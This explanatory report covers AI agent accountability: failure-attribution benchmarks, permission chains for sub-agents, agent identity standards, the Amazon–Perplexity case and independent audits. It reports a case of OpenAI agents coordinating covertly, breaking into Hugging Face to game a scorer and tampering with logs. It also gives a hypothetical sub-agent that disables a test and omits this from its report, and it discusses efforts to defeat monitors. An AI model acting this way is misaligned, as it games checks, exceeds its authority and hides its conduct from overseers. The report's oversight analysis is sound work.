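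The first two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They show progress since 2025, but the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so on the long logs one case changes the score by more than three percentage points. Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs and the right step in 35.7%.

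The last two rows come from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its classifier compares the wording of the steps within a run and picks the most suspicious one. The gap between its two scores probably has a lot to do with how researchers built Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), they injected an error into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This shows that the error caused the failure, because the same run succeeded without it, but the injection can leave traces in the wording.

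Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such marks in the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning. A simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found the faulty step in 95% of cases in one system and 100% in the other. In the second system, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the injected error. Models trained on those runs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose a real failure.

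#### What the record has to contain

Incomplete logs cause some of the difficulty. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant from 220 natural failures, recording what each agent received as well as what it produced. With the full trace and the correct answer to the task, their best method without re-running identified the step that caused the failure in 30.3% of cases, compared with about 17% with outputs alone. Letting the method re-run parts of the job raised the 30.3% only to 33.3%. They also judge that in at least 21% of cases in the Who&When benchmark, nobody could reliably find the cause from the outputs provided.

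The fields that companies commonly collect may be even less useful for tracing errors. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated jobs in which one component chose the wrong record and a later one updated it as instructed. Five models read versions of the trace with different fields removed. With only the general fields that the OpenTelemetry standard covers, they almost always recognised that a job had failed, but found the step where the error began in at most 0.5% of cases. The best model found that step in 97.2% of cases with the full trace, but no model found it without the content of the agents' decisions.

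Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs with different origins but identical visible records, a causal version of the problem with delegations. The only correct answer in these cases is that the evidence is insufficient to identify the origin. Two of the five models named a single culprit every time, even when told to hold back if the evidence was insufficient.

#### Disagreement about blame

People reading the same trace don't always agree on the cause either. Before discussing the hard cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on which agent was the cause and 0.64 for agreement on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

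Which agent is to blame depends partly on what one thinks each agent was supposed to do. If one agent invents a fact and another has the job of checking facts, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. A strict reading of the usual definition would blame the agent that invented the fact, because it made the earliest correctable error. Chen and colleagues' rule makes sense for someone repairing the system when the checker is easier to fix. But under their rule, benchmark labels partly reflect how duties are divided among the agents, and many companies have never written that division down.

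### Ines's task and Karl's

The parent column in the harness's log already links the library updater to Ines's request, but the invoicing system and the mail service record every agent's actions under one company account. With a gateway, the 10:09 entry would carry a delegation identifier, and the company could tell the customer whether the agent opened the invoice to study the tax error or to prepare a reminder.

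The reminder with the doubled tax is harder to trace. Suppose that, during Ines's task, the code editor corrected the calculation for new invoices but not for existing ones, and Karl's task then used an existing invoice. The agent sent the reminder under Karl's delegation, but the amount was wrong because of the original programming error, which had not been corrected in that invoice. A search for everything done under Karl's delegation would find the reminder but miss the repair. Following the cause would lead to the code editor, which had no authority over reminders.

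Current attribution methods would probably miss this because they start from the log of a single run known to have failed, and both runs here ended with a report of success. The two tasks are connected by the stored invoice, which one failed to correct and the other read. To find that connection, an investigator would have to start with the invoice and look up every delegation that had touched it, which is possible if the gateway's records include the resource.

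Who is to blame for the disabled test depends on the choice of rule. If the company expects the code editor to review its sub-agent's work, Chen and colleagues' rule assigns the blame to the code editor, which left the test out of its report. If nobody gave the code editor that duty, the blame stays with the updater, or with whoever let the updater edit tests.

### When a sub-agent exceeds its parent's authority

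Suppose the company had allowed the code editor to change the invoicing program but not its tests. The library updater starts with the default tools, which can edit any file in the project. It then disables the test, which the code editor, its parent, wasn't allowed to do.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, has a rule against this. A sub-agent gets only the authority that everyone above it in the chain also has. If *A*₀ is what the original principal may do and *A*₁ to *A*ₖ are the permissions of the agents below, the last agent may do only what appears in all of them:

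authority = *A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₖ

The code editor doesn't have permission to edit tests, so the updater can't edit them either, whatever its own settings allow. If the company withdraws a permission anywhere in the chain, every agent below that point loses it too. Shah and Kathrotia include a similar check in their design. They note that it only compares two lists and needs no language model, so a harness could run it before every action. They would also record how many times an agent has used an approval, because a sub-agent that retries a payment could otherwise use the same approval twice.

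Applied strictly, the rule would have prevented any agent acting only on Ines's authority from repairing the invoicing program, because she works in billing and presumably can't change the program herself. Someone at the company would have to grant that permission separately. This is inconvenient, but it produces a more accurate record, which shows that Ines asked for the repair and a named manager allowed agents to change the code.

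That record also helps determine who is responsible for the result. A sub-agent can't compensate a customer, and blaming the library updater only identifies the step involved. If the company left the default tools in place, it should answer for what the updater did with them. If the company set the limit correctly but the harness failed to enforce it on sub-agents, much of the responsibility moves to the developer. Ines should answer for what she asked for and any warnings she ignored, but she bears little responsibility for a permission she didn't know existed.

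The hardest case is a sub-agent that gets around a limit that the company set properly and the developer built with reasonable care. Tracing can show that this happened and during whose task, but it can't show that anyone was at fault. It still seems right for the company to deal with the customer first, since the company chose to use the agent and the customer had no say. The company can then take up its own claim with the developer, for which it will need the record of what each agent in the chain was allowed to do at the time.

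## How outsiders can tell that an agent is acting, and for whom

The wholesale company's records may show that its agent sent a reminder on Karl's authority, but neither the customer who received it nor the registry that supplied the tax library can read those records. Each sees only the message or request it received, so any information about the origin has to be attached. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed are attachments of this kind.

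### What an identifier can convey

An identifier can convey four things, and the people able to confirm them differ.

| What it conveys | On Karl's reminder | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| That the actor is an AI | "An AI agent sent this message" | The wholesale company; the customer can only read the label |
| Which system it is | The maker and version of the agent | The developer, or the company that hosts the agent |
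| Which running instance | The session that handled Karl's request | Whoever runs the agent, from its logs |
| Which principal stands behind it | The wholesale company, and within it Karl | The company, or the login service that verified Karl |

To dispute the bill, the customer needs the company's name and a reference number for the session. The registry would benefit more from knowing which version of the system is running, which could help it block a release that floods it with downloads.

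Chan and colleagues leave open which outputs should carry an identifier and who should see it. A purchase might need one even if a search does not, and a bank might see an identifier that the shop can't. They would also let the attached agent card state whether a person or another agent started the instance. How well an identifier survives depends partly on the output's format. An image could carry a watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture, but a determined user can easily remove it.

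A label by itself does not prove who sent it. Web browsers send each site a line of text naming themselves, called the user agent string, but any program can send the same string as Google Chrome. A site that wants to verify the sender needs a digital signature.

### How a signed request works

Suppose the library updater runs on the servers of a hosting company, which signs its agents' web requests. The download then goes as follows.

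1. **Key.** The host creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. **Signed request.** When the updater asks for the tax library, the host's software uses the private key to compute a signature over parts of the request, including the registry's web domain and an expiry time. It attaches the signature and a pointer to the public key.
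3. **Lookup.** The registry fetches the public key and tests the signature. If the test succeeds, someone with the host's private key signed those parts of the request. A thief who copies the request can't use it at another site or after it expires.
4. **Decision.** The registry applies its own rules. It can allow the download, slow it down, refuse it or ask for a login.

The signature identifies the host, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe, that the host describes it accurately, or that anyone asked for the download.

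### The main proposals

The procedure above broadly follows Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signing the requests of automated visitors that builds on an existing standard for signing web messages. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took it up in 2025. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests that year, before the group had finished, and Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, also began checking such signatures for its customers without waiting.

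Agents that deal with other agents need a fuller description. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025 and then handed to the Linux Foundation, each agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's name, provider and skills, and the kinds of login it accepts. It resembles the agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed, but it describes a service that others can call and doesn't have to name the person the service is acting for at a given time. The protocol allows the provider to sign the card but doesn't require it.

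Authenticated delegation shows whom an agent is acting for. It extends OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password, and OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to a website through another company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining three tokens, or signed digital statements. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do. A service could then check that Karl allowed this agent to read invoices and send reminders until Friday. This is the most informative of the proposals and also the most demanding, because the service has to trust whoever verified Karl.

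In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, including how far companies could adapt standards such as OAuth to agents. The paper is meant for gathering comments and planning a demonstration, so it contains no rule for websites to enforce. Building on OAuth still seems sensible, because many services already use it and could add agents without a second login system.

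### When a sub-agent makes the request

A host will usually sign for all its agents with the same key, so the registry receives the same name whether the orchestrator, the code editor or the library updater asks for the file. That name is enough for the registry to complain to the host, which can look up the sub-agent if it has kept the delegation records described earlier.

Tokens can carry more information about who is acting and for whom. If the updater reuses the code editor's token, the service can't distinguish the two agents. An OAuth extension called token exchange avoids this. The updater presents the token it was given to the login service and receives a new one, which names Ines as the person it acts for, the updater as the current actor and the code editor as an earlier actor. But under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the principal and the current actor,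 and earlier actors are listed only for information. A service that follows the standard therefore won't detect when the updater has more authority than the code editor had, so the login service has to prevent this when it issues the new token.

The chain can also end at a tool. The Model Context Protocol forbids a server from passing on the token it received from an agent, because a token meant for one service shouldn't give access to another. The server needs separate credentials for the service it calls. This is good security practice, but that service can identify only the tool server unless the new credentials also name the agent and its principal.

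### The duty to tell people

Signatures and tokens inform machines, but the European Union's AI Act has a much simpler rule for informing people. Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that those people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI system. The provider is usually the developer, but can also be a company that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name.

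The duty has two exceptions. It doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. It also doesn't apply to systems authorised by law for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the public uses them to report a crime. The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but appear not to have changed this paragraph, which would mean it has applied since 2 August 2026.

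It is less clear whether the article protects Karl's customer. The article refers to the "natural persons concerned" without limiting them to the system's user, so a developer who sells an agent for corresponding with customers should have to make the agent tell those customers that it is an AI. Exchanging emails with such an agent is surely a direct interaction, and nothing in a polite email makes it obvious that an AI wrote it.

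However, Karl used a coding agent, which its developer intended to interact with staff. The developer could argue that writing to customers was the wholesale company's idea. A single reminder that expects no answer may also not count as an interaction. If Karl had read the draft and sent it himself, the customer would have been dealing with Karl. The better reading is probably that an agent sold with a mail tool, and able to send messages without review, is intended to interact with whoever receives them. Otherwise, developers could avoid the duty by describing their products as general-purpose. But a court could read "intended" more narrowly.

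Even on the broad reading, the customer would learn only that an AI wrote the message. Article 50(1) doesn't require the notice to name the system, the session or the principal.

### An agent that looks like its owner

An agent is hardest to identify when it works inside its user's browser and account, as in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

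After a customer logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser returns on later visits. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, points out that Chrome and Firefox handle these cookies the same way Perplexity's browser does. Amazon can tell from the cookie whose account is in use, which is more than most outsiders know about whom an agent is acting for. But it can't tell from the cookie whether the customer or Perplexity's Assistant is choosing the products.

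Amazon nevertheless noticed the Assistant's activity in August 2025. In a letter to Perplexity that October, Amazon (2025) accused the company of hiding this activity by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome, and insisted that agents in its store act transparently. The accusation is weaker if it rests on the user agent string alone, because Comet and Chrome are built on the same open-source code, and browsers built on it often send similar strings. But Perplexity could have added a marker to show when the Assistant was in control, and Amazon had asked it to disclose this.

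#### The arguments

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it committed fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon also said that Comet created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop.

Perplexity replied that users should be free to choose their own assistants. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it accused Amazon of "litigious bullying". In a statement carried by The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it also suggested that Amazon had a commercial motive, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Perplexity argued legally that none of its computers ever entered Amazon's, because the user's browser fetched the pages and the Assistant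 acted at the user's direction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

#### The rulings

In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon suspended the ban and overturned it on 4 August.

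The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the statute. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals for using an agent. The parallel claim under California law failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September.

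The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws and to the facts before them, so it does not give agents a right to shop unannounced. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses how narrow the ruling is. In a comment on the same post, law professor Eric Goldman cites a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead.

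In September, Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, and showed users a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaching Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which accused it of misleading the appeals court.

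On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge, in the latest ruling, had removed some of Amazon's claims in that complaint but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling only allows Amazon to try to prove those claims. Because the August ruling depended on how the software communicated with Amazon, the law could treat different versions of one agent differently.

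Amazon and Perplexity both treat disclosure and permission as a single question, but a shop could have a right to know that an agent is placing an order without having a right to refuse it. Amazon can currently block an agent easily once it identifies itself, so Perplexity has a good commercial reason not to identify its agent.

### The case against identifiers

Amazon's conduct supports the objection that sites will use identifiers to discriminate. The EFF brief objects to giving companies a veto over how the public uses the open web, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant to protect. Amazon, however, compares agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent that runs a shopping service better than one that clicks through pages its owner could have opened by hand. A rule against refusing agents merely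 because they compete, with exceptions for overload and security, would greatly reduce the disadvantage of identifying an agent honestly, though someone would have to decide whether each refusal was really for one of those reasons.

Identifiers can also reduce people's anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do most of someone's shopping, reading and correspondence, information about the agents is nearly equivalent to information about the person. A permanent number would let sites link the person's separate visits. The remedy is to send each site only the information it needs. A site that serves public pages might learn only that a visitor is an agent and which host is responsible for it, while a bank would also learn who the principal is. The host could keep the link to a named person and release it only in response to a specific complaint, though this would make the host a tempting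 target for thieves and governments.

Hosts and security companies would gain power too. Anyone can publish a key, but each site must decide whose keys to trust, and most small sites will probably accept a list from a company such as Cloudflare. A student running an agent on a home computer may never get onto that list. Open admission rules, a right of appeal and several competing lists would help.

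None of this makes a fraudster's agent identify itself. A missing identifier could mean a human visitor, a careless developer or a criminal, and a site that treats every unsigned visitor as suspect will mostly inconvenience people. A signature is weaker evidence when an agent uses its owner's browser, because a key stored on the owner's computer can be copied. Identifiers are much more useful when an agent makes a mistake and its operator is willing to answer for it. The wholesale company did not want to deceive its customer, and it would have learned of the doubled tax sooner if the reminder had ended with a session number and an address for complaints.

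## What independent auditors can examine

An address for complaints helps Karl's customer only if someone works out what went wrong. The wholesale company could investigate, but the customer would have to take its word for the result. An independent audit would give the customer a more reliable account.

### Audits, tests and checks of procedure

People often use "audit" for two kinds of work besides examining past behaviour. A test before release puts a model through artificial tasks to see how it tends to behave. A check of procedures examines whether a company has suitable safeguards and uses them. In the invoicing case, an auditor examining past behaviour would read the logs to find out which agent disabled the rounding test and which reports left that out. Before release, a developer could have given the same model a project with failing tests and counted how often it disabled one. A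 check of procedures would establish whether the wholesale company limits what its agents may edit and whether anyone reads the logs.

A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which can make it look worse than it is, contrary to what most people would expect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often one would misbehave.

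METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, does all three kinds of work. It investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Its list of publications, *Updates*, includes a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, which is evidence that an agent could evade the monitors but not that any agent has.

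### What each level of access can establish

How much an auditor can find out depends mainly on what the company hands over.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company's conclusions follow from the evidence it cites | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| Selected transcripts | That a behaviour occurred, and often how | How common it is, and what the company left out |
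| Full internal transcripts | How often the recorded behaviour occurred, in what order, and which agents took part | Anything missing from the record, and what would have happened in other conditions |
| The model itself | How its behaviour changes when the conditions change | What it did in the past, unless the auditor also has transcripts |

An internal report is only a little better for auditors than a public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers in this position can spot a weak argument, but they will miss any incident that the company's staff missed.

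An auditor who sees only selected transcripts depends on whoever selected them. Even a random sample is likely to miss rare events. If 1 run in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, a random sample of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of including one. An auditor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. A full set of transcripts avoids this problem, but someone has to read them.

Access to the model is most useful for finding out why an agent behaved as it did. An auditor who suspects that an impossible task led an agent to cheat can run a solvable version of the task and compare the agent's behavior. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw chains of thought that customers usually don't see.

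### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case so far of outsiders reconstructing what a large group of agents did. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

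Hugging Face investigated the breach first, using its own logs. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of agents was responsible. The logs were good evidence of what the intruder did, but Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the agents until OpenAI came forward the following week.

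OpenAI then investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and published a technical report in August. It also invited in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is 91 pages long. According to its opening, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), the three worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and focused on 7 to 13 July.

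They had the agents' transcripts, including the reasoning, and the messages the agents had sent each other. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that one agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and that agents that received them often delegated parts to others. In a sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Even if the sample was random, it is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

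Nobody had started these agents as sub-agents of the coordinator, so a log with a parent column, like the one in the invoicing example, would show 1,200 separate runs. An auditor could connect them only through the messages.

#### What the agents were trying to do

When OpenAI first disclosed the attack, the agents' apparent motive was to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agents had developed a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days on ways to make the scorer accept it.

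This order of events supports METR's reading, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to break in for them. The test's design probably contributed too. On *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, one commenter cites the report's estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. Another points out that ExploitGym's published scorer penalises answers obtained by an unintended route, so the agents' worry was reasonable even if OpenAI's version worked differently.

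The agents also tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that they were usually targeting the scorer and only rarely trying to avoid detection by people. The distinction helps in judging the agents' intentions but matters less to an auditor, who would have a false log either way. In a separate post in October, METR urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

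#### What the investigators could not settle

The investigators' main difficulty was determining what caused the agents' behaviour. They could not run the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't check whether the model would do the same thing with different instructions or without the impossible tasks. They could read the reasons the agents wrote down, but couldn't test whether those reasons produced the behaviour.

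The time limits left other gaps, since OpenAI had defined the week in scope and related activity had begun in May. Commenters on LessWrong objected that the investigators were limited to seven agreed questions and could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Greenblatt acknowledged there that the team had not examined what happened at the end of the agents' runs. In OpenAI's favour, it had planned for only two days on site but invited the team back twice when the data proved insufficient.

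The investigators also had to trust an AI system to do much of the reading. Three people working eight hours a day would need about seven weeks to read 70,000 messages at one minute each, and that doesn't include the transcripts. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had taken part in the attack. OpenAI paid for the analysis, which cost roughly $400,000 at its list prices.

Sol's analysis was often too generous. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The team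 noticed no lies but admitted that it might not have detected them, as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

This weakness affects the counts of agents and messages much less than the conclusions about motive, because a simple program can count messages. Hugging Face's records offer a further check on everything that happened on its side, since neither OpenAI nor its agents wrote them.

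#### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report lists agents using an internal service to communicate in May and compromising it in early July, which caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, but within days the agents had set up a new message board.

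An outage is easy to treat as a technical fault, and someone would have had to read the agents' transcripts together to see that a group had caused this one. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such evaluations only after the attack. The transcripts METR used to reconstruct the week already existed while it was happening. The failure was therefore mostly in reading the record and responding to it, and better logs alone would not have prevented the attack.

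### METR's proposal for regular assessments

Investigations prompted only by disasters miss other misbehaviour. In July, METR called on AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. It wanted independent researchers to conduct these investigations, or at least review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the main questions as what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. In September, METR's president told senators that such work is needed because policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

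On 14 October METR proposed a regular two-step assessment. Evaluators would first survey the misbehaviour a company has on record, then assess whether that record understates the risk.

The second step matters because a short list of incidents can mean good behaviour or poor detection. Suppose a company has recorded 12 serious cases, and its monitors cover 60% of its agents' runs and catch half of the serious cases in them. The true number is then probably nearer 12 / (0.6 × 0.5) = 40. This calculation assumes that agents behave equally well in unmonitored runs, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that.

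To estimate the two rates, evaluators need to know which runs the monitors cover, in addition to having the list of incidents. They also need to plant known cases of misbehaviour and measure how many the monitors catch. Exercises like the three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring provide some of this information. But planted cases give the right rate only if they resemble real ones, and an agent trying to hide may be harder to catch than a tester imitating one.

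Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has a similar plan. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to support: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests found no tendency toward subversion, the model never attempted subversion during internal use, and the monitors would have detected the reasoning behind an attempt. Evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth, as METR's survey depends on its second step.

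### Evaluators inside the companies

Assessments like these need long and deep access, which companies started to offer in autumn 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to host outside evaluators and give them access like that of its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with six METR researchers on 15 October, the day after METR's proposal.

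Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier. Its team has company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it may share some details when the need is great enough.

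OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

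| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site, mostly on one week of activity, without the main model | OpenAI could redact |
| METR's review published on 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR at Anthropic, announced on 15 October | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto; redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
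| Apollo at OpenAI, announced on 16 November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR published its 20 October review after the new terms but wrote it under the old ones, so the date is misleading. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything. Readers know this only because Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed it at the top of the review, and other auditors should do the same.

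### Promises and laws

None of these arrangements creates a legal duty to the public, and neither does the White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the accord's signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board. OpenAI presents its November agreements as carrying out the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

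Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028, and California law provides for a registry of auditors. A registry can help people find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't by itself give auditors access to a company's records. Until 2028, most of what the public learns from outside auditors will therefore depend on companies' consent.

Federal law could strengthen or weaken independent oversight. Members of Congress have proposed bills on it, including the AI Kill Switch Act. But a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Whether it would override the audit laws depends on the final text, and Congress may not take up the bill.

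### Can auditors do the job?

#### Independence

Companies choose their own auditors, and critics doubt that auditors chosen this way can be independent. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies provide access to their models and free computing. It relies on donations and, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, accepts none from the companies it evaluates or their employees. But some of its staff used to work for those companies, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

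Control over access probably gives an AI company more influence over its auditors than money does. A LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI could decline to invite METR to the next investigation if it disliked the report. Giving up the veto protects a finding once an auditor has made it, but the company still chooses whom to invite next time. The commenter proposed a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States whether or not the airline agrees. A law that let a regulator assign the auditor would achieve much the same for routine audits.

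#### Confidentiality

Some evidence about AI models would help attackers or competitors, so companies have legitimate reasons to keep it from the public. Auditors can also become a security weakness. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for models that were already public, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's solution is to let a few people see nearly everything and publish their reasoned conclusions. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This worked smoothly while there was little to redact. METR later concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI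 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR disclosed that some of the findings most important to its conclusions were missing, so readers knew about the gap but couldn't check the argument.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, argues that it is too early to speak of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. In her view, experts who disagree about what the evidence means need to see it and argue about it, and a trusted auditor's verdict can't replace that. Her argument applies most strongly to forecasts of risk. An auditor who has the transcripts doesn't need a theory of AI risk to establish whether 700 agents joined an attack.

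#### Volume

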